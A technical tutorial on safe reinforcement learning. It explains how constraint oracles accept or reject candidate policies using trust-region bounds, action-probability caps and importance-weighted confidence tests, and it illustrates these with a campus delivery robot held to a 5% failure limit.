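# Checking candidate policies against a safety constraint before accepting them in reinforcement learning

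## How a learning loop checks a new policy before adopting it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. It takes actions, receives a numerical score for each result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect higher scores. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, and is now usually a neural network. Learning means replacing the policy with a new one, often many times, and nothing in the basic method guarantees that the new policy is better than the old one, or even acceptable. Berducci and Grosu warn in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) that a small change to a policy's parameters can unexpectedly harm its performance.

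A learning system can check a new policy before adopting it. The learning algorithm proposes a *candidate policy*, and a separate procedure, the *constraint oracle*, compares it with a stated safety limit and returns "accept" or "reject". If the candidate is rejected, the system keeps its *current policy*, the last one that passed. Despite its name, the oracle can be wrong, and much of the research concerns how often it accepts policies that violate the limit or rejects policies that satisfy it.

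Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels across a university campus. Each delivery run is an *episode*, which starts at the depot and ends when the robot hands over the parcel, runs out of time, or fails. The robot fails if it bumps into something or gets so stuck that a person has to fetch it. The operator accepts failure in at most 5% of episodes.

### The constrained problem

At each step the robot is in some *state* (its position, its speed, whatever its sensors pick up), and the policy, written π, gives a probability to each possible action. After the action come two numbers: a *reward*, which the system tries to collect, and a *cost*, which it has to keep low. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts, because a reward or cost that arrives t steps into the episode enters the total multiplied by γ to the power t. The expected totals are

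$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big],$$

where r and c are the reward and cost at each step and the average runs over all the episodes the policy could produce. The constrained problem is to find the policy with the largest J(π) among those with J_C(π) ≤ d, where d is a limit that the user sets. The name for this set-up is a constrained Markov decision process, and *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) credits it to Eitan Altman. There can be several costs, each with its own limit.

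Berducci and Grosu set the cost to 1 when the system violates a safety requirement and 0 otherwise, and they end the episode at a violation. The average cost per episode is then the share of episodes that fail, so "at most 5% of episodes" means d = 0.05. This is exact only without discounting (γ = 1). With γ = 0.99, a failure at step 300 adds only about 0.049 to the total, so a robot that crashed at step 300 in every episode would satisfy a discounted limit of 0.05. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses undiscounted sums over an episode of limited length, which is what the robot needs.

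The standard safety constraint is a limit on average cost, which is fairly weak. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of an industrial process with a maximum temperature, where overheating carries a high cost. Keeping the expected cost under its threshold limits the average over many episodes, but the process can still overheat in any one of them. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, distinguish this constraint from a limit on the probability of ever leaving the safe states and from a hard limit that must hold at every step.

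According to *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a limit on average cost can imply a limit on the probability of failure if the cost is chosen suitably, but the two limits are not equivalent. Suppose the robot kept driving after a bump and the cost counted bumps. A policy that has ten bumps in 4% of episodes and none in the rest averages 0.4 bumps per episode. It meets a 5% limit on the probability of failure but far exceeds a limit of 0.05 on the average cost. Any policy that meets the 0.05 limit also meets the 5% limit, because every episode with a failure adds at least one bump to the count. If the episode ends at the first bump, the two limits are the same, so the robot's rule can take either form.

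A third kind of constraint bans particular actions in particular states. In *SAFEADAPT*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) start from a function that labels a state-action pair unsafe if it has any chance of leading directly to a dangerous state. One of their test environments is a frozen lake with holes in the ice. A policy counts as safe if its preferred action is permitted in every state where some action is unsafe. They argue that engineers can often write down forbidden pairs without knowing how the environment behaves in general. An oracle can check such a ban by going through a finite list of states and looking at what the policy would do in each. It can only estimate a failure rate from a limited sample, because the rate depends on a whole distribution of episodes.

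### The loop, step by step

1. Begin with a current policy that meets the constraint.
2. Let the learning algorithm use the data collected so far to propose a candidate.
3. Run the check on the candidate.
4. If the oracle accepts, the candidate becomes the current policy. If it rejects, the current policy stays. Either way the system collects more data and goes back to step 2.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents an early and influential version of this check. Its algorithm returns either a new policy or "No Solution Found", and an outer loop called Daedalus runs it repeatedly as data come in. Safety here means a minimum expected reward rather than a limit on a separate cost, but the logic of the check is the same.

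The structure has since spread beyond robots and neural networks. In *NLPG* (2026), the policy is a set of written instructions for a language-model agent, and revised instructions take effect only after passing a selection stage. In *ReForge* (2026), the language model Claude Opus 4.7 rewrites the program that picks the picture quality of streamed video, and the new version replaces the old one only if it passes a test.

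Now the robot. Its current policy fails in roughly 4% of episodes. The oracle runs each candidate for 1,000 trial episodes and calculates a 95% *confidence bound*, a ceiling that the true failure rate exceeds with a probability of at most 5%. It accepts if that ceiling is no higher than the 5% limit. (The two fives are a coincidence: one is about failures, the other about how far to trust the sample.)

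The first candidate brakes earlier at crossings. It fails in 30 of its 1,000 trials, which gives a bound of about 4.0%, so the oracle accepts it and the robot now drives with this policy. The second candidate is quicker because it cuts through a crowded courtyard. It fails in 44 trials. Its measured failure rate of 4.4% is under the limit, but the bound is about 5.6%, so the oracle rejects it and the robot keeps the first policy.

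Terms for the procedure that accepts or rejects a new policy vary. Thomas and colleagues call it a "safety test", *ReForge* uses "acceptance test", and much recent work, including *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), prefers "gate". Some authors reserve "oracle" for whatever determines the correct answer. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) uses a gate that is easy to run to make the decisions, and a safety oracle that is harder to run, because it needs exhaustive simulation or a formal proof, to determine whether they were right. In *The Alignment Flywheel*, by Malomgré and Simoens (2026), a Safety Oracle scores single proposed actions or plans while the system runs, and a separate layer decides how to respond to the score. This is closer to a *shield*, which blocks or replaces unsafe actions one at a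 time. Here "constraint oracle" always means the fallible procedure that accepts or rejects a whole policy, and a "check" is one run of it.

### Four choices in designing an oracle

The designer has to choose **which property to check**. Berducci and Grosu allow the limit to be absolute, like the robot's 5%, or relative to the policy already in use. If the robot's current policy fails in 3% of episodes, a candidate that truly fails in 4% meets the absolute limit but breaks a rule of "no worse than now". Combining several risks into one number can hide an increase in one of them. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026), on updates to personal software agents, compares the worst category of risk before and after the change, so a risk in any other category can rise without breaking the rule. A separate veto for severe cases partly addresses this. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* recommends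 comparing versions task by task as well as by overall score, because a net gain can hide tasks that the previous version could do and the new one cannot.

The **evidence** an oracle relies on can be a calculation from the size of the change, records of the old policy at work, trials of the candidate, a formal proof, or cautious use in the field. A candidate tends to look good on the data that shaped it, so Thomas and colleagues search for a candidate with one fifth of their data and keep the other four fifths for a single test. *ReForge* changes the random seed in its acceptance test, which catches gains that depended on one particular draw of noise, but it replays the same 16 recorded episodes that the language model used to work out the revision. Passing therefore cannot establish that the revision works on the network as a whole, which the paper evaluates later on other episodes held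 back for that purpose.

**The margin** is the amount by which a candidate must exceed the acceptance threshold. *Safe Personal RSI* uses measured values without a statistical guarantee. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) shows what a guarantee requires in the simpler setting of predictive models. If each model's measured error is within ε of its true error, the comparison between old and new can be off by up to 2ε. The rule therefore accepts a new model only when its measured error is at least 2ε + τ lower than the old model's. This ensures that the true error falls by at least τ, provided the models stay within a class simple enough for the ε bound to hold.

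Requiring a margin of confidence before adopting an update can slow learning. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* describes an experiment by Ma and Wu on a simple pushing task, in which two gates tested the same stream of candidate updates. The gate with a very cautious confidence bound accepted none of them, while a gate with a bound better suited to success-or-failure data accepted 31.6%, at 2,000 episodes per stage. In separate runs, adopting every update led to better learning than using either gate. Robo-COP, another simulated system, had the opposite result. It scored 73.8% when it adopted only verified improvements and 65.8% when it fine-tuned on a fixed schedule. Both systems used gates that test for improvement, so the results are evidence about how caution affects learning but not about how many dangerous policies a gate would stop.

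Finally, a loop needs a rule for **what follows a rejection**. The simplest is to keep the current policy and wait for more data. Another is to take a smaller step. Thomas and colleagues can blend the new policy with the initial one. In an even blend, an action that had probability 0.4 under the initial policy ends up with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7, whatever probability the new policy gives it. They fix the proportions before the test, but a loop could also shrink the step after a failure. Anisimov and colleagues avoid rejections by first computing a *certified region*, a set of policy parameters within which every policy provably meets the constraint. Whenever an update falls outside the region, they move it back to the edge.

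A loop can also try another candidate after a failed check. Berducci and Grosu's algorithm resumes training and tests again, up to a set number of times, and returns the old policy if every test fails. Thomas and colleagues point out that if each test wrongly passes a bad policy with probability δ, testing two policies and taking whichever passes can raise the chance of error to 2δ. Berducci and Grosu divide δ among their safety requirements but do not adjust it for repeated tries on the same test data, so their stated guarantee looks too strong whenever the first try fails.

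The remaining option is to park the robot and call a human. This is the right response when there is reason to doubt both the current policy and the candidate.

### The two errors, and why "reject everything" is not always safe

A *false acceptance* is accepting a candidate that breaks the constraint, and a *false rejection* is rejecting one that respects it. Both definitions refer to the true failure rate, which the oracle cannot observe. The oracle rejected the robot's courtyard policy after 44 failures in 1,000 trials. That result is compatible with a true failure rate of 4.4%, which would make the rejection false, and with one of 5.3%, which would make it correct.

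A false acceptance deploys an unsafe policy, while a false rejection discards an improvement. Given the same evidence, a stricter oracle makes fewer false acceptances but more false rejections, and an oracle that rejects every candidate never makes a false acceptance. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) acknowledges that an algorithm which always answers "No Solution Found" formally satisfies every safety constraint in its framework, and relies on the objective function to mark such an algorithm as useless. Scrivens handles the same problem by adding a second requirement. Over an endless run of updates, the total chance of false acceptance must stay finite, and the expected number of good updates accepted must also grow without limit.

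An oracle that rejects every candidate policy is often criticized as useless, but it may also be unsafe. It leaves the starting policy in place permanently, so the system is exactly as safe as that policy. The system will keep meeting the safety limit if the starting policy meets it and the environment doesn't change, but either condition can fail.

The starting policy may be bad. Berducci and Grosu begin one of their experiments with a random policy, and they guarantee only that, with high probability, an update does not increase the expected cost. If a robot starts out failing in 30% of episodes, a loop with that guarantee could satisfy it by rejecting every candidate, and the robot would keep failing at the same rate. The 2017 paper says its approach suits cases where an existing way of making decisions is acceptable to fall back on. Without one, a result of "No Solution Found" leaves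 the user with no acceptable policy.

The environment may also change, and J_C(π) depends on it as well as on the policy. Thomas and colleagues assume that starting conditions and the workings of the environment stay fixed, and they warn that otherwise their guarantees are only approximate. Anisimov and colleagues instead expect that conditions and goals will often shift after deployment, which is why a policy needs updating. Even going back to an older policy can fail for this reason. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* describes a robot whose earlier grasping policy no longer works with the revised software around it, and advises restoring all the matching components together.

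The delivery robot can breach its 5% limit even if the oracle has never wrongly accepted a policy. In winter, when the paths are icy, the policy that used to fail in 3% of episodes fails in 8%. Suppose the learning algorithm now proposes a policy that copes better with ice and fails in 6%. An oracle that enforces the 5% limit follows its rule and rejects the new policy, so the robot keeps using the one that fails in 8%.

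## Bounds calculated before the new policy is run

The check that uses the fewest resources is done without running the candidate. If the current policy meets the constraint and the candidate behaves almost the same way, the candidate cannot do much worse, and theory can bound how much worse. Similar network parameters do not guarantee similar behaviour, so the bounds below are based on how much the candidate's action probabilities differ from the current policy's.

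### The performance difference lemma

The *cost advantage*, written $A_C^{\pi}(s,a)$, is the expected extra future cost if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its current policy $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ from the start. A positive value means that the action is riskier than what the robot usually does in that state. The system can estimate the cost advantage from data collected while running $\pi$. In any state, the cost advantages average to zero over the actions $\pi$ chooses.

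The lemma expresses the difference in cost between any two policies through this one quantity. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, trace it to a 2002 paper by Sham Kakade and John Langford:

$$J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\;a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big]$$

Here π′ is the candidate policy, and $d^{\pi'}$ is the distribution of states it visits, with visits at step t weighted by $\gamma^t$. The factor 1/(1−γ) is the sum of these weights over all steps, which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

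The proof uses V(s), the expected discounted future cost from state s under the old policy. At each step under the new policy, the cost plus γ times V of the next state, minus V of the current state, equals on average the cost advantage of the action taken. When these quantities are discounted and summed over an episode, every V except the first cancels, which leaves the total discounted cost of the episode minus V of the starting state. Averaged over episodes, this is J_C(π′) − J_C(π).

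The lemma is exact however different the two policies are, but it averages over the states the *new* policy will visit. Suppose the robot's current policy goes round the crowded courtyard and the candidate cuts through it. Courtyard states would be common in that average, but the records contain hardly any of them. The only direct way to collect them is to run the candidate.

The standard way out is to average over the states the current policy visits and then limit the error this causes. For small changes the approximation, known as a *surrogate*, is accurate to first order. Achiam and colleagues prove that

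$$J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi)\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\;a\sim\pi'}\Big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)+\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\,D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\Big]$$

D_TV is the *total variation distance*, the amount of probability that has moved from some actions to others in state s. If the robot can only brake or drive on, and its probability of braking drops from 0.6 to 0.5, the distance is 0.1. ε is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions.

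The error term contains 1/(1−γ) twice. The first factor arises because one unusual action can put the robot on a different path for the rest of the episode, so a small shift in actions can shift the visited states by up to about 1/(1−γ) times as much. The second arises because costs add up over those states.

### From mixed policies to a trust region

Kakade and Langford's algorithm, *conservative policy iteration*, keeps the distance small by following the candidate policy with probability α and the old policy otherwise. In the bound above, this mixing multiplies the predicted change in cost by α. It also multiplies both ε and D_TV by α, so the error term scales with α². Because the error term shrinks faster than the predicted change as α decreases, a predicted improvement is guaranteed to be real when α is small enough.

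*Safe policy iteration*, which Matteo Pirotta and colleagues published in 2013, uses a sharper bound of this kind to decide how much to change the policy. Achiam and colleagues show that they can recover this bound from their own, up to some factors, by replacing the average distance between the policies with the distance in the single state where the policies differ most. Using the average makes the bound less pessimistic, because a rarely visited state in which the policies disagree completely has little effect on it.

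Their algorithm, *constrained policy optimization* or CPO, drops the mixing. It considers every policy whose average *KL divergence* from the current one, another measure of the difference between two probability distributions, is at most δ. This set is the *trust region*. From it CPO picks the policy with the highest surrogate reward among those whose surrogate cost is within the limit. A standard inequality says that total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, and substituting it into the bound gives CPO's worst case:

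$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}})\;\le\; d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

In this formula, d is the limit on expected cost, δ is the size of the trust region (in the previous section, δ was an error probability), γ is the discount factor, and ε is the worst-state advantage defined above.

With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the square root is about 0.141 and the numerator is about 0.014. Dividing by 0.0001 gives 140, so the bound allows the new policy to exceed its limit by up to 140. But if the cost per step is at most 1, the total discounted cost can never exceed 100, even for a policy that breaks the rules at every step, so every policy satisfies the bound.

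These settings are modest, since a δ of 0.01 lets about 7% of the probability move in an average state. To bring the excess down to 1 with ε unchanged, δ would have to be about 20,000 times smaller, and then only about 0.05% could move. An oracle that applied the bound as written would reject nearly everything except close copies of the current policy. The problem is worse for the robot, because its 5% rule is exact only at γ = 1, where the formula divides by zero.

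Because ε is a maximum over all states, including those the robot has never entered, it cannot be determined from a finite set of records. Someone has to assume a value or derive one from knowledge of the problem.

The 140-unit bound on CPO's constraint violation is a worst case. It covers the least favourable environment compatible with its inputs, and in most environments the violation would be smaller. Achiam and colleagues also describe an update that would always satisfy the constraint if the initial policy did. It penalises each candidate for its distance from the current policy, and it always has a solution because keeping the current policy is allowed. They chose not to use it because with γ near 1 the penalty is so steep that the steps might be tiny. CPO instead uses a trust region, which allows larger steps but may let an update violate the constraint.

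### What the software does: the line search

Even CPO's relaxed problem is too expensive to solve exactly for a neural network. In practice the algorithm runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, treats reward and cost as straight lines near the current parameters and the KL divergence as a quadratic, and solves this simplified problem for a proposed step. The simplification may be off, so a *backtracking line search* follows:

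1. Estimate the candidate's surrogate cost and its KL divergence from the batch already collected.
2. If both are within their limits, accept the candidate.
3. Otherwise shorten the step in the same direction and test again.
4. If a fixed number of tries all fail, keep the current policy.

The line search acts as a small constraint oracle inside the learning algorithm. Suppose the records put the robot's current failure rate at 4.0%, and the surrogate predicts 5.8% for the full step. The search rejects that step and tries half of it, for which the prediction is about 4.9%, and accepts. This test is much less strict than the one that rejected the courtyard policy, because it doesn't require a margin of confidence. The 4.9% is still a prediction, since the robot has not yet driven with the new policy.

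The update with the steep penalty guaranteed that the constraint would hold after every step. CPO guarantees only the worst case calculated above, and only if the algorithm solves its problem exactly, with true averages. In the software, the line search uses sampled averages and attaches no confidence level to them, so it gives only an estimate that the candidate is acceptable. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) also notes that CPO has guarantees at every iteration but that its practical version might violate the constraints during training.

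Achiam and colleagues added two safeguards to CPO. If a bad step leaves the current policy so far over the limit that the simplified problem has no solution, CPO proposes a step aimed only at lowering cost. They also add a safety margin to the cost, based on a learned prediction of how likely the robot is to enter an unsafe state soon. In their tests, this margin almost completely offset the approximation errors. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) instead improves the reward first and then projects the result back onto the set of policies that appear to meet the constraint.

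### Capping how much likelier any action can become

There is a simpler bound on the probability that an episode of limited length violates the safety constraint, which is what the robot's operator cares about. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) starts with a "base" policy known to be fairly safe and requires that, in every state, the new policy be at most α times as likely as the base policy to take any given action.

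Consider one particular episode of T steps that ends in failure. Its probability is a long product: the chance of the starting state, and then for each step the chance that the policy picks that action times the chance that the world responds as it did. Switching policies changes only the T action probabilities. Each grows by a factor of at most α, so the product grows by at most α to the power T. The same holds for every other failing episode, and adding them all up gives

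$$P_{\text{fail}}(\pi_{\text{new}})\;\le\;\alpha^{T}\,P_{\text{fail}}(\pi_{\text{base}})$$

Nobody needs to know how the environment works, because its part of the product is the same for both policies.

With T = 100 and α = 1.01, the factor is about 2.7, so a base policy that fails in 4% of episodes could become one that fails in 10.8%. With α = 1.1, the factor is about 13,800, and the bound would keep the robot's failure rate under 5% only if the base policy failed less than once in 275,000 episodes. Limiting the rise to 5% from a base rate of 4% requires an α of at most about 1.002, which would let the probability of an action rise from 0.4 to about 0.4009.

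The bound permits much larger changes to a base policy that is far safer than required. Cloete and colleagues show how to certify such a policy from its own episodes. If it completes 1,000 episodes without a failure, its true failure rate is at most about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. An allowed rate of 5% is almost 17 times higher, which permits an α of about 1.03. A safer current policy does not reduce CPO's excess in the same way, because the formula adds the excess to the limit d no matter how far below d that policy was.

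At every step, in both training and use, Cloete and colleagues replace the proposed action probabilities with the nearest ones that respect the cap, rather than testing a candidate policy and rejecting it. The user picks α to trade safety against performance. They acknowledge that for any α above 1 the bound reaches 1, and so becomes useless, once episodes are long enough, and that the method best suits short episodes. Anisimov and colleagues, whose certified regions limit the policy's parameters instead, make the same criticism.

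The theorem also holds if the environment changes, as long as no combination of action and outcome becomes more than α times as likely. Ice on the campus paths would violate that condition, because a skid that almost never happened in summer can easily become a hundred times as likely.

### Violations in experiments

Because the bounds are so loose, the case for these methods is mostly empirical. When each accepted policy is deployed, the relevant results are those for the policies used during training, but many papers report only the final policy's.

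The 2017 CPO experiments tracked the constraint value during training. Simulated bodies (a point, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid) earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone, or earned reward for collecting apples but had to avoid bombs. On average over five or ten runs, CPO brought the constraint value almost exactly to its limit and held it there. The comparison method, which adjusts the penalty for violations during training, often overshot the limit or overcorrected. In most of these tests, the plots show the constraint value with a safety margin added, which is the quantity CPO was controlling, and averaging can hide a bad run.

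*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tries to make the estimate itself pessimistic. It trains a second network, the critic, to overestimate the probability of failure, and uses it both to limit policy updates and to screen single actions. The robot draws up to 100 actions from its policy, looking for one whose estimated failure probability is low enough. The bound on the new policy's failure probability contains the same term as CPO's, minus a term that grows with the critic's average overestimate. With the numbers used above, that overestimate would have to be 1.4 to cancel the 140. This is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1, so the bound is no more usable as a literal check than CPO's.

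Across simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, the critic cut the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. CPO also got close to zero failures, but later in training. Failures continued even when Bharadhwaj and colleagues set the permitted rate to zero, mainly because the critic is inaccurate at first and has to be trained on failures. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) objected in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards* that drawing actions repeatedly is too slow for tasks that need an immediate response.

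The 2025 work by Mestres and colleagues addresses the sampling problem. Their algorithm, RL-SGF, chooses each step by solving a small optimization problem whose constraint includes a term that grows with the square of the step's length, to account for the error in a linear approximation. They also calculate how many episodes the estimates need so that, if the current policy appears safe, the next one is safe with at least a chosen probability. If a batch is too small, the algorithm collects more episodes before updating the policy. This restores the confidence level that the line search lacks, but it requires assumptions about how smoothly cost varies with the policy's parameters.

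RL-SGF was tested on a flat map with five obstacles, with episodes of about 50 steps and five runs per method. For a point that can move in any direction, 99.96% of the policies seen in RL-SGF's training met the constraint, compared with 99.88% for CPO and 27% or 85% for a method that adjusts a penalty for violating the constraint, depending on the starting penalty. For a wheeled robot that began with a random and usually unsafe policy, the figures were 99.83% for RL-SGF, 99.72% for CPO, and 2% or 83% for the penalty method. RL-SGF also collected more reward than CPO, with a clear difference for the wheeled robot.

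RL-SGF and CPO differ in safety by only about one policy in a run of 1,500, and policies were judged safe using the same kind of sampled estimate that guided the learning. The constraint was also lenient. If discounting is ignored, meeting it proves only that the point collides in no more than about half of its episodes. The wheeled robot had a looser limit, and meeting that proves nothing about collisions. Real collisions may have been far rarer, but the 99.96% figure measures how often policies met the limit, not how often journeys were safe.

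In *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present FCPO, which combines a trust region with a penalty on violations so that the update still has a solution when the current policy is over the limit. Its worst-case bound has the same excess term as CPO's, plus any violation the penalty allows. In a harder test, they trained five algorithms on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a public collection of simulated safety problems, for 10 million steps each, with a limit of 25 on average cost. They then evaluated the trained policies with ten random seeds.

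| Task | CPO, mean cost | FCPO, mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| PointCircle | 15.0 | 13.7 |
| CarCircle | 64.7 | 16.1 |
| PointGoal | 26.5 | 29.8 |
| CarGoal | 30.3 | 31.4 |
| Ant | 14.3 | 17.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 21.0 | 5.1 |
| Swimmer | 26.7 | 19.4 |
| Humanoid | 0.2 | 5.9 |

CPO ended under the limit in four of the eight tasks and FCPO in six. (CPO's result for CarCircle is identical to another algorithm's in every digit, which may be a copying error.) On the two Goal tasks, where the robot must navigate around obstacles that change position, both methods finished over the limit, FCPO by slightly more. Results also varied widely between evaluations. On PointCircle, FCPO averaged 13.7 with a standard deviation of 23, and CPO averaged 15.0 with a standard deviation of 59, so some evaluations probably went well past the limit of 25 even though the means were below it. All the policies came from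 a single training seed. On this evidence, an operator who relied only on the trust region and the line search would often end up with a policy that breaks its constraint.

Kanwar, Wagner and Ong (2025) find that existing methods which learn without a model of the environment often either fail to get violations near zero or become too conservative to do the task. Their method, *SB-TRPO*, reserves a fixed fraction of the best available cost reduction in every update and uses the rest of the step to improve reward. *SafeMPO*, by Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler (2026), approaches the constraint set gradually instead of trying to reach it in one update. It first solves for an ideal set of action probabilities that is guaranteed to be closer to the safe set, then trains the network to copy it. Mattick et al. report more stable early training and results that match or beat highly tuned rivals. But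 a guarantee of getting closer is weaker than an oracle needs, because a long run of policies may still violate the constraint and the network may copy the ideal solution imperfectly.

The estimates also get worse as policies get safer. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* that the error bound on a learned safety estimate grows as violations become rarer in the data, which they call the safety paradox. If the robot fails in 4% of episodes, a batch of 1,000 episodes contains about 40 failures from which to learn which actions are dangerous. At 0.1%, the batch contains about one, and the surrogate cost of the next candidate depends heavily on what happened in that episode.

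## Statistical tests on data from the old policy

The line search in constrained policy optimization predicts a candidate's cost from the current policy's records, but it does not bound the prediction's error. A statistical test on the same records can bound that error, still without running the candidate. The prediction step is called *off-policy evaluation*, which means estimating a candidate's behavior from data that a different policy collected.

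### Importance weighting

Actions that the candidate prefers are too rare in the old policy's log, and actions that it avoids are too common. *Importance weighting* corrects the proportions by counting some episodes more than once and others less than once. Thomas and colleagues give an episode τ the weight

$$w(\tau)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi'(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where π is the current policy, π′ is the candidate, and the product runs over the T actions in the episode. To estimate the candidate's expected reward, the method multiplies each episode's total reward R(τ) by its weight and averages over the log.

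In the ratio between an episode's probabilities under the two policies, the environment's part cancels, as it did in the bound by Cloete and colleagues, and only w(τ) remains. Writing p for the probability of an episode under each policy,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[w(\tau)R(\tau)\big]=\sum_{\tau}p_{\pi}(\tau)\,\frac{p_{\pi'}(\tau)}{p_{\pi}(\tau)}\,R(\tau)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi'}\big[R(\tau)\big]$$

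so the estimate is correct on average, without any model of the environment.

Suppose each of the robot's runs includes one crossing. The current policy brakes there with probability 0.5 and the candidate with probability 0.8. A run in which the robot braked has a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and one in which it drove on has a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. In a log of 1,000 runs, the robot braked in 500 and failed in 10 of those. It drove on in the other 500 and failed in 30. The current policy's failure rate is 4%. The weighted number of failures is 10 × 1.6 + 30 × 0.4 = 28, so the candidate's estimated failure rate is 2.8%.

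### High-confidence policy improvement

The 2015 algorithm by Thomas and colleagues turns this estimate into a check:

1. Split the log into a smaller part for finding a candidate and a larger part for testing it.
2. Search the smaller part for a single candidate. For each policy it considers, the search predicts the confidence bound that the larger part will give. Among the policies that it expects to pass, it picks the one with the highest estimated reward. If it expects none to pass, it picks the one with the highest predicted bound.
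3. Multiply each test episode's reward by its importance weight.
4. From these numbers, calculate a lower bound that exceeds the candidate's true expected reward with probability at most δ.
5. Accept the candidate if the bound reaches the required minimum. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

With few episodes, the search tends to find a policy that seems sure to pass the test but then fails it. Thomas and colleagues therefore limit how far the candidate may move from the initial policy. They choose the limit by cross-validation, repeatedly searching on part of the training data and scoring the result on the rest.

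For the robot, R can be 0 if an episode ends in failure and 1 otherwise, with a required minimum of 0.95. Weighting the failures instead and putting a ceiling on their rate can give the wrong answer. Suppose the current policy cuts through the courtyard in one run out of 1,000, and the candidate does so in every run. A log of 1,000 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no courtyard run. Every episode in such a log has a weight of zero, because the candidate would never have gone round, so the weighted failure and success rates are both 0%. A t-test on the failures would accept the candidate. The same test on the successes would reject it, which is correct because the log contains no evidence about the candidate.

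Thomas and colleagues note that importance weighting underestimates performance when the candidate takes actions that the current policy never takes. The same asymmetry follows, because underestimating a reward is safe but underestimating a cost can lead the test to accept a dangerous policy.

### How much data the test needs

Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest confidence bound. If n independent numbers all lie between 0 and b, their true mean is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than b√(ln(1/δ)/2n) below their average. For an observed failure rate of 3%, a limit of 5% and 95% confidence, the robot needs

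$$n\;\ge\;\frac{b^2\ln(1/0.05)}{2\,(0.05-0.03)^2}$$

episodes. With b = 1, which holds when no weight exceeds 1, this comes to about 3,745. If weights can reach 10, then b = 10 and the robot needs 100 times as many, about 374,500. For comparison, 12 failures in 400 direct trials would be enough for an exact calculation, but that calculation works only for unweighted success-or-failure data.

Large weights come from long episodes. The candidate differs only moderately from the current policy at each crossing, but these differences multiply, so the two policies can have very different probabilities of producing a whole logged episode. With five crossings per run, an episode in which the robot braked at all of them has a weight of 1.6 to the fifth power, or 10.5. With ten crossings, the maximum weight is about 110, and the Hoeffding bound requires about 45 million episodes. That figure overstates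 the difficulty because few episodes reach the maximum, but the typical spread of the weights also grows exponentially with the number of crossings. The average squared weight is 1.36 with one crossing, about 22 with ten and about 470 with twenty.

One way to make the estimate vary less is to weight each reward only by the ratios up to the moment it arrives. Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, used this "per-step" version in most of their work on recommendation systems because it reduces the variance and is still correct on average. It doesn't help with the robot, whose reward arrives at the end of the episode and is therefore still weighted by every ratio.

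*Doubly robust* evaluation instead starts from a learned model's predictions and uses the weights only to correct them. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, tried it as an acceptance check on Mountain Car, a simulated car that must build up momentum to leave a valley. They generated up to 40 candidates from four splits of the data and ten blends with the current policy, then chose the one with the highest lower bound, keeping the current policy if no bound exceeded that policy's value. Choosing the highest of many bounds favours those that are high by chance, so the true confidence is lower than the formula for a single candidate implies. The 2015 algorithm avoids this by testing only one candidate.

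### Three kinds of bound

Thomas and colleagues offer three ways to calculate the lower bound. All three assume independent episodes and an unchanging environment, but they make different assumptions about the weighted rewards.

The *concentration inequality* makes no further assumption except that the rewards are not negative. It first cuts every weighted reward above a threshold c down to c. This can only lower the average, so the lower bound remains valid. If Ȳ is the average after the cut and s² the sample variance, the bound is

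$$\bar{Y}-\sqrt{\frac{2s^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

The algorithm sets aside one twentieth of the data to choose c. Hoeffding's margin is proportional to the largest possible value, but the main term of this margin depends on the variance, and the term with c shrinks faster as the log grows. The test therefore needs about 1,250 episodes instead of 3,745 for the robot with all weights equal to 1, and about 75,000 instead of about 412,000 with the five crossings.

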